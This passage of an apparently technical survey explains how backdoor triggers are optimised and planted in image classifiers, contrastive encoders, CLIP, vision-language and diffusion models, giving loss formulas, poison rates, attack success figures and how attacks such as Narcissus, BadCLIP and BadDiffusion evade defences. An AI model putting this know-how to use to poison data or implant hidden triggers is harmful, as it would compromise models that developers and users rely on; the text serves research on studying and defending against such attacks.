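| Data set | Poisoned images | Narcissus | BadNets, wrong labels | Blended, wrong labels | BadNets, correct labels | Blended, correct labels |
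|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 97.4% | 88.1% | 78.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| PubFig | 3 of 12,454 (0.024%) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 85.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary BadNets patch reaches 88% with the same 25 images if the attacker may mislabel them, so the learned trigger's main advantage there is that it works with correct labels. On the other two data sets, the fixed triggers fail even with wrong labels, so the learned trigger also works with fewer images. Zeng and colleagues suggest that PubFig is especially easy to attack with Narcissus because faces vary less than general objects and larger images leave more room for a pattern. They tested one target class per data set, so the results don't show how much the choice of class matters.

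The CIFAR-10 training included random cropping and flipping, and BadNets still reached 88%. This is further evidence against the claim that augmentation defeats fixed patches. On Tiny-ImageNet, the developers' augmentation also included rotation, and BadNets failed, but the two data sets differ in too many other ways to attribute the failure to rotation.

The trigger changes no pixel in the training images by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. To activate the backdoor, the attacker multiplies the pattern by three, which raises the maximum change to 48 levels. The claim of invisibility therefore applies mostly to the training data. Blended used a maximum of 51 levels both in training and when activating the backdoor. With a limit of only 2 levels in training, the ASR was still about 31%.

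A strong pattern could also succeed as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, without a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues list an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the attack's success depends on poisoning. However, they don't specify in the table which trigger they used for that value. The obvious control would be to test the magnified Narcissus pattern on an unpoisoned model.

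The same method can produce a patch, which partly answers Saha and colleagues' objection. For a physical version of the attack, Zeng and colleagues restricted the pattern to a small square and optimised it at random positions and under random image changes, so that it would still work when photographed.

#### Searching without gradients

Gradients are convenient for optimising a trigger, but not essential. In *Color Backdoor* (2023), Jiang and colleagues use a trigger that shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount. They find the shift by particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and moves them all towards the best candidates found so far. The *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) gives the population as 200, so each round requires scoring 200 possible triggers. This is feasible because a uniform colour shift has only a few numbers to adjust.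 The search would be much less efficient for a full CIFAR-10 pattern, which has 3,072 numbers.

Jiang and colleagues chose a colour shift because it survives processing that often destroys other inconspicuous triggers. Cropping or flipping an image leaves its overall colour almost unchanged. To keep the result natural, they allow only shifts that stay within limits on three measures of image similarity, including SSIM.

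### Optimising a network that makes the patterns

When every image carries the same trigger, a defender can search for that one pattern. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a single change that moves every image into the same class. If each image has its own trigger, such a change may not exist.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a generator, a neural network that produces many different triggers. The attacker trains it together with the classifier, so the generator learns to produce effective triggers while the classifier learns to respond to them. Nguyen and Tran point out that these triggers don't depend on the image. Any of them works on any picture, so a defender can reuse them.

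Nguyen and Tran's own generator g takes the image as its input. The triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + m g(x),

where the mask m is the same for all images and sets where the pattern appears. During training, about 10% of the examples carry their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. The remaining examples are clean.

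With these losses alone, the generator would settle on one pattern for everything. Nguyen and Tran therefore add a diversity loss,

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

where x and x′ are now two different clean images. It becomes large when different images receive similar patterns.

The ASR was 99.5% on MNIST, 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. BadNets already exceeded 95% at similar poison rates in the Neural Cleanse tests, so there was little room for improvement. A generator is therefore useful mainly for avoiding detection. It does little, if anything, to reduce the number of poisoned images needed. The triggers were not perfectly specific to their images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.7% on clean images but 88.2% on images with another image's trigger.

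LIRA also makes a pattern for each image, but adds it faintly to the whole picture:

T_ξ(x) = x + g_ξ(x), with ‖g_ξ(x)‖∞ ≤ ε.

Doan and colleagues report that the changes amount to 0.1% to 0.5% of the input, and that people usually see no difference when ε is below 0.01. They claim a 100% ASR on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. They compare LIRA with WaNet, which slightly warps the image by a hand-designed rule, and not with BadNets or Blended. They chose WaNet because it was the strongest earlier attack, but this choice means that LIRA's improvement over a simple patch is that its trigger is harder to see.

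LIRA also has no poison rate in the usual sense. Each training step uses a clean and a triggered version of every image and weights them equally, as if half the data carried the trigger. This suits an attacker who publishes a finished model but is useless to one who can only contribute a few images. The backdoor is also harder to use, because someone has to run the generator on each new image, which rules out a printed sticker as the trigger.

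Attackers later combined a trigger generator with bi-level optimisation to backdoor diffusion models, as they had for image classifiers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had used bi-level optimisation to produce invisible triggers for classifiers.

### Optimising the poisoned images

Saha and colleagues draw a random 4 × 4 grid of colours, enlarge it into a patch, and use it as the trigger without adjusting it to the model. They optimise the training images instead, so that a model learns to respond to the patch even though none of those images contains it.

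Suppose the attacker wants patched pictures of a source class, such as coffee pots, to pass for a target class, such as dogs. Let s̃ be a coffee pot with the patch, x_t a clean picture of a dog, and φ(x) the features that a trained network computes for an image in one of its later layers. The attacker looks for an image z that solves

min over z of ‖φ(z) − φ(s̃)‖², with ‖z − x_t‖∞ < ε.

The image z looks like the dog to a person, because no pixel differs from x_t by more than 16 of 255 levels, but its features in the network resemble those of the patched coffee pot. The attacker labels z "dog", which looks correct to anyone who checks it. A model that learns to classify z as a dog will then tend to classify patched coffee pots as dogs too.

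One such image would work for only one coffee pot with the patch in one place. Saha and colleagues therefore produce many at once and choose new source images and patch positions at every step, an idea they take from universal adversarial perturbations. Making 100 poisoned images took about five minutes on one graphics card.

They tested the method on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each pair, they retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on 800 clean images of each class plus the poisoned ones. The ASR below is 100% minus the accuracy on patched source images, since a two-class model that misclassifies an image must have chosen the other class. The poison rate is the poisoned share of all fine-tuning images.

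| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Hidden Trigger | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 11.1% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 20.0% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The results vary by about 15 percentage points between pairs of classes, so the two attacks perform about equally well. Hidden Trigger's advantages are that the labels are correct and that nobody can find the patch in the training data. It doesn't reduce the number of poisoned images. Patch size made a much bigger difference than the choice of attack. With 100 poisoned images, the ASR was 37% for a patch 15 pixels wide and 88% for a patch 60 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide.

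The attack is weaker when there are more classes. With 20 classes, it fooled the model on 69.3% of patched images from one chosen source class, but on 30.7% when the patch had to work on every class. With 1,000 classes and one source class, it fooled the model on 36% of patched images using 400 poisoned images, and on 63% using 1,000.

Truong and Le cite this paper as an example of trigger optimisation, but its trigger is as arbitrary as a BadNets square, so it can't support their argument that a better trigger reduces the poison rate. Narcissus is much better evidence for that.

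Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that Hidden Trigger is ineffective when the victim trains a network from scratch, because the features then change throughout training. They instead use gradient matching, in which the attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on mislabelled, triggered images would. The attacker also retrains the surrogate along the way, so that the poisoned images suit a model that has already begun to learn from them. This approach is closer to the bi-level problem than Hidden Trigger's, which uses a single fixed network. Souri and colleagues demonstrate the attack on ImageNet and in black-box settings.

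Sleeper Agent and Hidden Trigger still need enough poisoned images to work. Zeng and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, a far lower poison rate than those Saha and colleagues used. Sleeper Agent reached an ASR of 6.0% and Hidden Trigger 4.9%, even though both only had to fool the model on one source class.

### Dependence on a surrogate

Optimising against a surrogate is risky for Hidden Trigger even when the victim starts from the same network. Saha and colleagues optimised one set of images against an earlier layer of AlexNet. The attack success rate was 49.6% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35.4% when the victim retrained the last three.

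Narcissus is less sensitive to a mismatch between surrogate and victim. Zeng and colleagues tried every combination of three architectures as surrogate and victim on CIFAR-10, and the ASR was above 97% in seven of the nine cases. The lowest ASR was 82.1%, with an EfficientNet-B0 surrogate and a ResNet-18 victim. EfficientNet-B0 reached only 87.8% against itself, while GoogLeNet, the most accurate of the three, was the best surrogate against every victim. The quality of the surrogate therefore seems to matter more than its similarity to the victim. But all three are convolutional networks, so the test can't show whether the trigger would transfer to a very different design, such as a vision transformer.

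The surrogate's training data can also differ from the victim's. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, after ensuring that the two shared no classes, and then briefly on images of the target class. Without any target-class images in the surrogate's training, the ASR was still 85.9%. Training on them for 15 rounds instead of five reduced the ASR from 97.4% to 83.8%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the surrogate's confidence in the target class was by then so high that the loss gave almost no signal for optimising the trigger.

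LIRA and the attack by Nguyen and Tran don't need a surrogate, because the attacker trains the victim's model. This avoids the uncertainty of relying on a surrogate, but it assumes the attacker has much more access.

### Tests against defences

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and works on every image. The Narcissus trigger is not small, and no CIFAR-10 class stood out when Zeng and colleagues ran the defence on a poisoned model. Nguyen and Tran's attack uses triggers that do not work on every image, and it also stayed below the detection threshold on all three data sets.

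Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the model. Against Narcissus it reduced the ASR only from 97.1% to 90.8%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the trigger uses the same neurons as real images of the target class, so a defender can't remove the backdoor without making the model worse at recognising that class. Nguyen and Tran similarly found that accuracy on clean images never stayed well above the ASR, however many neurons they pruned.

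A stronger defence, I-BAU, repeatedly constructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues say a single round removes most older backdoors, but Narcissus kept some of its effect after 100 rounds, and the results fluctuated. With more rounds, the constructed triggers began to resemble real objects and clean accuracy fell, which supports the idea that the backdoor is entangled with ordinary features.

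Defences that examine the training data gave mixed results. Spectral signatures, a statistical test for images with unusual features, found none of Hidden Trigger's 100 poisoned images in eight of ten experiments, and 8 and 55 in the other two. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside the images that a model learns fastest, on the theory that triggers are easy to learn. When the data contained 25 images poisoned by Narcissus, it set aside 500 images, none of them poisoned, and the final attack success rate was 98.5%.

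A simple frequency test detected every Narcissus image, because the optimised noise contains far more fine detail than a photograph. Zeng and colleagues then allowed only smooth patterns, which reduced detection to 59%. However, the attack lost most of its saving in poisoned images, because it now used 0.8% of the training data, 16 times as much as before, to reach an ASR of 90.3%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 95.6% to 93.2%.

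All these tests date from 2019 to 2022, and the attacks' designers chose and ran the defences themselves. The more recent results in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* are a reason for caution about stealth claims from that period.

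## Learned triggers in contrastive and vision-language models

Contrastive learning trains an image encoder without labels. The encoder is a network f that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers describing what the image shows. In each round of training, the developer makes two versions of every image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it at random. Training pulls the embeddings of these two versions together and pushes the embeddings of different images apart. Anyone can later train a small classifier on the embeddings.

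SimCLR, a common method of this kind, minimises for each image

−log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ),

where s⁺ is the similarity between the embeddings of the two matching versions, each s⁻ is the similarity to some other image, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Take τ = 0.2 and a single other image. With s⁺ = 0.9 and s⁻ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02. If s⁻ rises to 0.8, the loss is 0.47, although the two matching versions are as close as before. Researchers call this pressure to spread embeddings out "uniformity". BYOL and SimSiam, two other methods that appear in the attack papers, compare an image only with itself and keep the embeddings apart by indirect means.

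### Why fixed patches do poorly without labels

Contrastive training on images alone uses no labels, so an attacker who can only contribute images has none to falsify. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), usually known as SSL backdoor, pastes a fixed patch onto pictures that already show the target class, such as trucks. If one version of a picture keeps the patch and the other shows mostly the truck, training brings their embeddings closer together. Adding the patch to any other picture should then move its embedding towards those of trucks.

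*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a fixed patch often fails to backdoor a contrastive encoder. Random cropping and recolouring damage the patch, and uniformity, which pushes the embeddings of different images apart, weakens whatever link to the target class remains. If the target class is trucks, for example, an encoder that responds strongly to the patch gives all the poisoned trucks similar embeddings, and training then separates them.

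Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) give direct evidence for the first reason in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and compared two ways of placing a small patch. When the patch was always in the lower right corner, the ASR was between 10.5% and 11.2% for the three learning methods, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Placing it in random positions raised the ASR to between 33.2% and 53.1%. Augmentation did much less damage to the BadNets patch in Zeng and colleagues' classifier tests, but the poisoned images there had wrong labels, which the model could fit by learning the patch.

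The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Sun and colleagues measured how closely the two versions of each poisoned image matched during SimCLR training, and how far apart the poisoned images spread. With their learned trigger, the versions matched better and the images spread less than with fixed triggers. This fits the explanation, but the triggers differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied the uniformity pressure alone.

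### A trigger optimised against simulated training

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is to simulate the victim's training and look for a trigger that survives it. A generator network g with weights ψ adds a faint pattern to each image, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels. The attacker chooses ψ to maximise the average of

S( f_θ(t₁(g_ψ(x))), f_θ(t₂(x_r)) ),

where x is any clean image, x_r is a real picture of the target class, t₁ and t₂ are random augmentations, and S measures similarity. The weights θ are those that a surrogate encoder reaches by contrastive training on the poisoned data, so the problem is bi-level, like the one for attackers of classifiers who can only contribute images.

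As in LIRA, the attacker alternates between training the surrogate and improving the generator. In each round, they poison the target-class images with the current generator. They occasionally restart the surrogate from scratch so that the generator doesn't adapt to one encoder. Every step includes random augmentation, so patterns that cropping destroys score poorly and the search moves away from them.

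Sun and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 with each part removed. Without the trigger search, the ASR was about 12%. With the search but not the simulated training, it was 72% against SimCLR, 60% against BYOL and 17% against SimSiam. With both, the ASR was at least 84% against all three. The search therefore accounts for most of the gain against SimCLR and BYOL, while the simulation makes the trigger work across learning methods.

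They also tried Narcissus, the trigger that Zeng and colleagues optimised against a classifier. With a limit of 32 levels, four times their own, it reached 73% against SimCLR and 59% against BYOL, but only 3.5% against SimSiam. A trigger optimised for a classifier can carry over to an encoder, but not reliably.

### CTRL, a trigger designed to survive augmentation

Li, Pang and colleagues designed a trigger by hand to survive augmentation. Their attack, CTRL, adds a faint wave pattern to an image's colour. The attacker separates colour from brightness, converts the colour channels into frequencies, increases two chosen frequencies by a fixed amount, and converts the result back. The pattern repeats across the whole picture, so almost any crop contains it. It is also harder to notice than a similar change in brightness, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. The researchers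 did not optimise the trigger, and they describe it as a heuristic that is not necessarily the best one.

They explain the attack with a simplified model in which the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture, (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r), of the embeddings of the target-class image x and the trigger r. Multiplying out the similarity between two versions of this image gives one term that matches the image with itself, one that matches the trigger with itself, and a cross term

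α(1 − α)( f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) ),

where the plus sign marks the second version. Training increases the cross term along with the rest, and this ties the trigger to the target class. The factor α(1 − α) is largest at α = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At α = 0.9 it is only 0.09, so a trigger that drowns out the image should work worse than a moderate one.

In their experiments, the encoder's ASR rose to 100% and then fell back to zero as they strengthened the trigger in both the poisoned and the test images. In a classifier trained with labels, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there. An encoder has to place triggered images close to real ones, whereas a classifier only has to detect the trigger, however far apart those images are.

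This overlap also makes poisoned images harder to find. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifiers learn poisoned images much faster than clean ones, while in contrastive learning the loss falls at a similar pace for both. Anti-backdoor learning relies on that difference in speed, so it has little signal to use in contrastive learning.

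Sun and colleagues ran SSL backdoor, CTRL and their own attack at a poison rate of 1%. In every case, clean accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. The values are attack success rates.

| Data set | Victim's method | SSL backdoor (fixed patch) | CTRL (hand-designed) | Sun and colleagues (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 20.8% | 32.2% | 91.3% |
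| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 17.0% | 23.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 12.9% | 34.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 33.6% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 41.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 10.2% | 65.0% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 6.2% | 46.6% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 13.9% | 43.2% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 13.1% | 35.6% | 98.6% |

The learned trigger does better than CTRL in every comparison, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, CTRL's attack success rate (ASR) was 85.3% in its own paper but 32.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the victim's training, because their encoders reach about 90% clean accuracy and those in the CTRL paper about 80%. On ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, however, CTRL's ASR was lower in its own paper (20.4%) than in their tests (46.6%). The CTRL paper's abstract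 also reports an ASR of at least 99%, but this requires a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. With equal strength, the same test gave 36%.

The two attacks differed more clearly when the victim's augmentation on ImageNet-100 included Gaussian blur. CTRL's ASR fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, while the learned trigger's stayed at 99%. Sun and colleagues had included blur in their simulated training. This is a practical advantage of optimisation, since the attacker can list the likely augmentations and search for a trigger that works under all of them. The learned trigger also transferred from a convolutional surrogate to a vision transformer, with an ASR of 82.7%.

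Although the poison rate is only 1%, all the poisoned images come from one class and make up a large share of it. On CIFAR-10, the 500 poisoned images are a tenth of the truck class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the attacker poisoned every apple image in the training set. On ImageNet-100, the 1,300 poisoned images are as many as an average class contains. An attacker who posts images on the web could hardly reach such a share of any common category.

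Some of the supporting results are also inconsistent. An appendix lists an ASR of 12% for the learned trigger against SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2, but Sun and colleagues give the same temperature for an earlier experiment in which the attack worked well. Another list gives an ASR of 91% for an unpoisoned model, which may be a misprint. The main results do not depend on either figure, but an independent replication would be useful.

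### BadCLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, applies contrastive learning to images and text together. It has one encoder for each, and training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest phrase.

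Fixed triggers work well on these models. An attacker can pair a patched picture of a dog with a caption about bananas, so that the caption acts as a wrong label. *CleanCLIP* (2023) cites earlier work in which an attack succeeded with a BadNets patch on just 0.01% of the training pairs, and finds that Blended and other triggers also work. A review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, concludes that contrastive models in general can be backdoored with far fewer poisoned samples than supervised ones. However, the low poisoning rates come from models trained with captions, and the results for models trained on images alone don't support the generalisation.

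There was so little room to improve the ASR itself that *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead optimised the trigger to survive the user's defences. The attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean CLIP model, then publishes the result. A cautious user may fine-tune it again on clean data. Liang and colleagues reason that this removes a backdoor when the clean data contradict the poisoned data. The two conflict less if triggered images already have nearly the same embeddings as images of real bananas.

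The trigger is a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. Write v for a clean image of some other class, v̂ for the same image with the patch, b for a real picture of a banana, f for the image encoder and d for the distance between embeddings. For one image, the attacker chooses the patch to minimise

L_text + λ₁ max(0, d(f(v̂), f(b)) − λ₂ d(f(v̂), f(v)) + η).

L_text is the contrastive loss with banana captions as the matching text, so it draws the patched image towards the target's text embedding. The second part draws the patched image towards real bananas and away from its unpatched version. With λ₂ = 1, as in the experiments, it stops once the patched image is closer to the real bananas than to its unpatched version by the margin η. CLIP's weights stay fixed during this search. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on 500,000 image–caption pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) carry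 the patch and a banana caption.

Liang and colleagues compared the attack with several others, including an adaptation of Dual-Key, an earlier attack with an optimised patch (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021, *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*). They measured the ASR before any defence, after ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs, and after fine-tuning with the stronger method from the CleanCLIP paper.

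| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% |
| Blended | 97.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Dual-Key, adapted | 98.2% | 84.5% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |

The learned patch is barely better than a fixed one before any defence, but it leads by more than 70 percentage points after CleanCLIP. Both parts of the loss contribute, since the ASR after CleanCLIP was 74.5% with only the text part, 65.2% with only the image part and 87.6% with both. Selecting which images to poison added another two points.

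The gap was even larger when Liang and colleagues trained a new classifier on the image embeddings instead of using the text encoder. BadCLIP's ASR was 99.1%, while BadNets, Blended and the adapted Dual-Key attack all stayed below 0.2%. The other attacks probably failed because they move the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the word "banana" but not close to those of banana pictures, which the new classifier is trained on.

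Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) also use the name *BadCLIP*, but their attack targets prompt learning, in which a developer adapts CLIP by adjusting its text prompts. They report an ASR above 99% in most cases on 11 data sets. *BadCLIP++* (2026) returns to the first *BadCLIP*'s goal of surviving defences. It reports a near-perfect ASR in tests with 19 defences, with the same poison rate of 0.3% and a small trigger that resembles a QR code. As with the first *BadCLIP*, the claimed progress is mainly in persistence and stealth.

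### Dual-Key

The attack by Walmer and colleagues targets visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. The backdoor needs two triggers at once. In their main example, the model answers "wallet" to any question that begins with "consider" if the picture has a small patch in the centre. Either trigger alone should do nothing, so a user is unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

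The image trigger is the difficult part because models of this type first run the picture through a pretrained object detector that the attacker can't change. The detector passes on features only for the objects it finds most clearly. If it doesn't detect the patch, the rest of the model receives no information about it and learns to rely on the trigger word alone.

Walmer and colleagues therefore optimise the patch so that the detector mistakes it for a particular object with a particular attribute, such as purple flowers. They choose the patch p to minimise

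Σᵢ [ CE(objectᵢ, flowers) + λ CE(attributeᵢ, purple) ],

where i runs over all the boxes that the detector draws on the patched picture, CE is the cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), and λ = 0.1. They average this over many pictures, and 10,000 are enough. The search involves only the detector, so the attacker can finish the patch before training the question-answering model.

To teach the model to give the target answer only when both triggers are present, the attacker divides the poisoned data into three equal parts. The first part has both triggers and the answer "wallet". The second has only the word and the third has only the patch, and both keep their correct answers. For each patch, Walmer and colleagues trained eight models and measured how often they gave the target answer with both triggers and with the word alone.

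| Patch | Poison rate | Both triggers | Word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magenta | 0.1% | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain magenta | 1% | 78.5% | 22.7% |
| Optimised (purple flowers) | 0.1% | 91.1% | 1.3% |
| Optimised (purple flowers) | 1% | 98.3% | 1.1% |

The optimised patch works better with a tenth of the poisoned data than the plain one with the full amount. This is some of the clearest evidence that a better trigger lowers the poison rate an attack needs, since the model, the task and the attacker's access are the same in all four rows. A photograph of real purple flowers wouldn't have worked as well. Patches cut from pictures of the chosen objects performed very poorly, often worse than plain colours.

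The flower patch was the best of five, but the others also averaged at least 89% ASR. Across 240 models with various detectors and designs, optimised patches averaged 91.8% and plain ones 77.2%. Optimisation helps here because the model that has to learn the patch receives it only through a detector. In separate models with only one trigger each, a word trigger worked every time.

### Attacks on models that write text

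Current vision-language models write free text about a picture, such as a caption or an answer to a question. According to *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), two attacks on these models, VL-Trojan and Shadowcast, produce poisoned images that are indistinguishable from benign ones in the internal features of the model's vision encoder. Hidden Trigger also matched features inside a network. The 2025 paper objects that most such attacks need access to the model's internals or a changed training objective. It proposes semantic triggers, which work through the meaning of the input and are planted by poisoning the data alone.

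Other attacks mainly optimise the model's weights, and the trigger matters less. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, which inserts a fixed text into otherwise good captions and answers, and VLOOD, which does the same without access to the original training data. VLOOD uses one loss to preserve the model's normal behaviour, another to keep the altered answers consistent with the picture, and a weighting between clean and poisoned examples that changes during training.

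The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers several attacks in this group. BadToken fine-tunes the model and uses a clean copy of the vision encoder to keep the embeddings from drifting, while BadVision retrains only the vision encoder. The benchmark also includes a text trigger optimised by a character-by-character search. The search produced the string "zbw", which the researchers insert anywhere in the user's instructions. Searching over characters suits text because an attacker can't change a letter slightly, as they can a pixel.

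### Why one pass is enough for generated text

*Phantasia* (2026), which describes another attack on vision-language models, treats the answer as a sequence of tokens that the model samples given the image and the question. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model takes 100 steps to generate an answer of 100 tokens. This might seem to rule out single-pass optimisation, in which the attacker improves the trigger with gradients from one evaluation of the network.

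An attacker can optimise a trigger against a vision-language model without generating the output one token at a time, because the attacker already knows the target text. Suppose the target is "a red bus" and each word is one token. When a user runs the model, it produces "a", adds "a" to its input to produce "red", and then adds "red" to produce "bus". To optimise the trigger, the attacker supplies the picture with the trigger, the question and the whole target text at once. The network calculates a prediction at every position in parallel, and a mask stops each position from using later tokens. One pass therefore gives the probability of "a" at the start, of "red" after "a", and of "bus" after "a red". Developers train language models in the same way and call it teacher forcing, since the model continues from the correct text rather than its own output.

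Say the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is

−log 0.5 − log 0.2 − log 0.8 = 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.53 (to two decimals, before rounding the terms).

The loss equals −log 0.08, where 0.08 is the probability that the model would write "a red bus" if it sampled its answer token by token. One backward pass gives the gradient of all three terms with respect to the trigger. "Red" is the least likely token, so the attacker can reduce the loss most by raising its probability. If a better trigger raises every token's probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32 and the model writes the full target 73% of the time.

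This calculation is exact. To produce the target, the model must start with "a" and continue to "a red", and the attacker knows both prefixes before running the model. If the model starts with "the", it has already missed the target, whatever it writes next. Random sampling isn't a problem either, because the attacker supplies the earlier tokens and never needs a gradient through a random choice.

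The method requires the attacker to fix the target word for word. TrojVLM places its target text inside a caption that otherwise describes the picture, and the definition in *Phantasia* only requires the answer to contain the target somewhere. Many different answers therefore count as a success, and one pass scores only one of them. The attacker can write a complete answer for each training picture and optimise for that, but the loss then does not reward other wordings that would work equally well.

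## How a trigger is planted in a diffusion model

The first attacks on diffusion models added the trigger δ to the starting noise ε, so that the model generates ordinary images from ε and the target, usually a single picture, from ε + δ. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) and BadDiffusion developed this kind of attack at about the same time, and both used fixed triggers. The main difficulty was getting the model to respond to a trigger in the noise at all.

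### Why stamping training images is not enough

BadNets stamps a patch on training images and changes their labels, but an unconditional diffusion model has no labels to change. If an attacker stamps a grey box on some of the training photographs, the model learns to generate an occasional photograph with a grey box, but it learns nothing about a grey box in the starting noise.

An attacker who contributes images can influence only x_0, not the noise that training mixes with it. The image's weight is close to zero by the last step, so a pattern stamped on the image has almost vanished at the noise levels where generation begins. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on other generators could train on pairs of triggered inputs and desired outputs. A diffusion model's loss contains no such pairs, because training never runs from starting noise to finished image.

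Adding the trigger only at the last noise level would not work either. The sampler removes noise gradually, so after one step the image still contains nearly all of the trigger, which the network must handle again at the next step. The attacker needs a rule for how much target, noise and trigger to mix at every step. Using such a rule alters the forward process, which requires control of the training program. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* states that BadDiffusion modifies both the data and the diffusion steps, so *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) understates the access the attack needs when it classes it as data poisoning.

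### One formula for three attacks

The altered forward process has the form

x̂_t = a(t)·target + b(t)·ε + c(t)·δ.

*Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) credits this general form to TERD, a defence that covers several attacks at once. The mixture must be almost purely the target near t = 0 and noise plus trigger at t = T. The attacks differ in how the mixture changes between these two points. VillanDiffusion, the third attack in the table, is a later generalisation of BadDiffusion.

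| Attack | a(t), target | b(t), noise | c(t), trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1 − ᾱ_t) | 1 − √ᾱ_t |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | γ√(1 − ᾱ_t) | (1 − γ)√(1 − ᾱ_t) |
| VillanDiffusion | set by the model | set by the model | a schedule rising from 0 to 1 |

BadDiffusion leaves the first two weights as they are in ordinary training and gives the trigger δ a weight of 1 − √ᾱ_t. Near step 200 of 1,000, √ᾱ_t is 0.8, so the mean of the mixture is 0.8·target + 0.2·δ. Near step 670, √ᾱ_t is 0.1 and the mean is 0.1·target + 0.9·δ. A pixel that is black (−1) in the target and white (+1) in the trigger therefore has a mean of −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 near step 200 and −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 near step 670. The noise around the mean has a standard deviation of 0.6 near step 200 and almost 1 near step 670.

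The mean can also be written as δ + √ᾱ_t·(target − δ). BadDiffusion is therefore ordinary diffusion of the image "target minus trigger", with everything shifted by δ. (One line of the paper's derivation gives the trigger the weight √(1 − ᾱ_t) instead, but the other formulas fit together only with 1 − √ᾱ_t.)

During training, BadDiffusion replaces δ with a clean photograph that has the trigger pasted on it, so the background varies between examples. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds only the trigger to the noise.

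TrojDiff blends the trigger with the noise, reducing the noise to make room. With γ = 0.6, the trigger's weights at the same two steps are 0.24 and 0.40, and the noise's weights are 0.36 and 0.60. Chen and colleagues chose this form because a diffusion model works with values roughly between −1 and 1, and simply adding a trigger would change that range. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), the key difference between the two attacks is the mixture of noise and trigger that each altered process reaches at step T. The survey adds that TrojDiff has a separate schedule for the trigger, while BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule.

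*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) takes a(t) and b(t) from whatever model it attacks and chooses c(t) to fit. This extends the attack to score-based models, in which the image keeps a constant weight while the noise grows until it hides the image.

### What the network learns to predict

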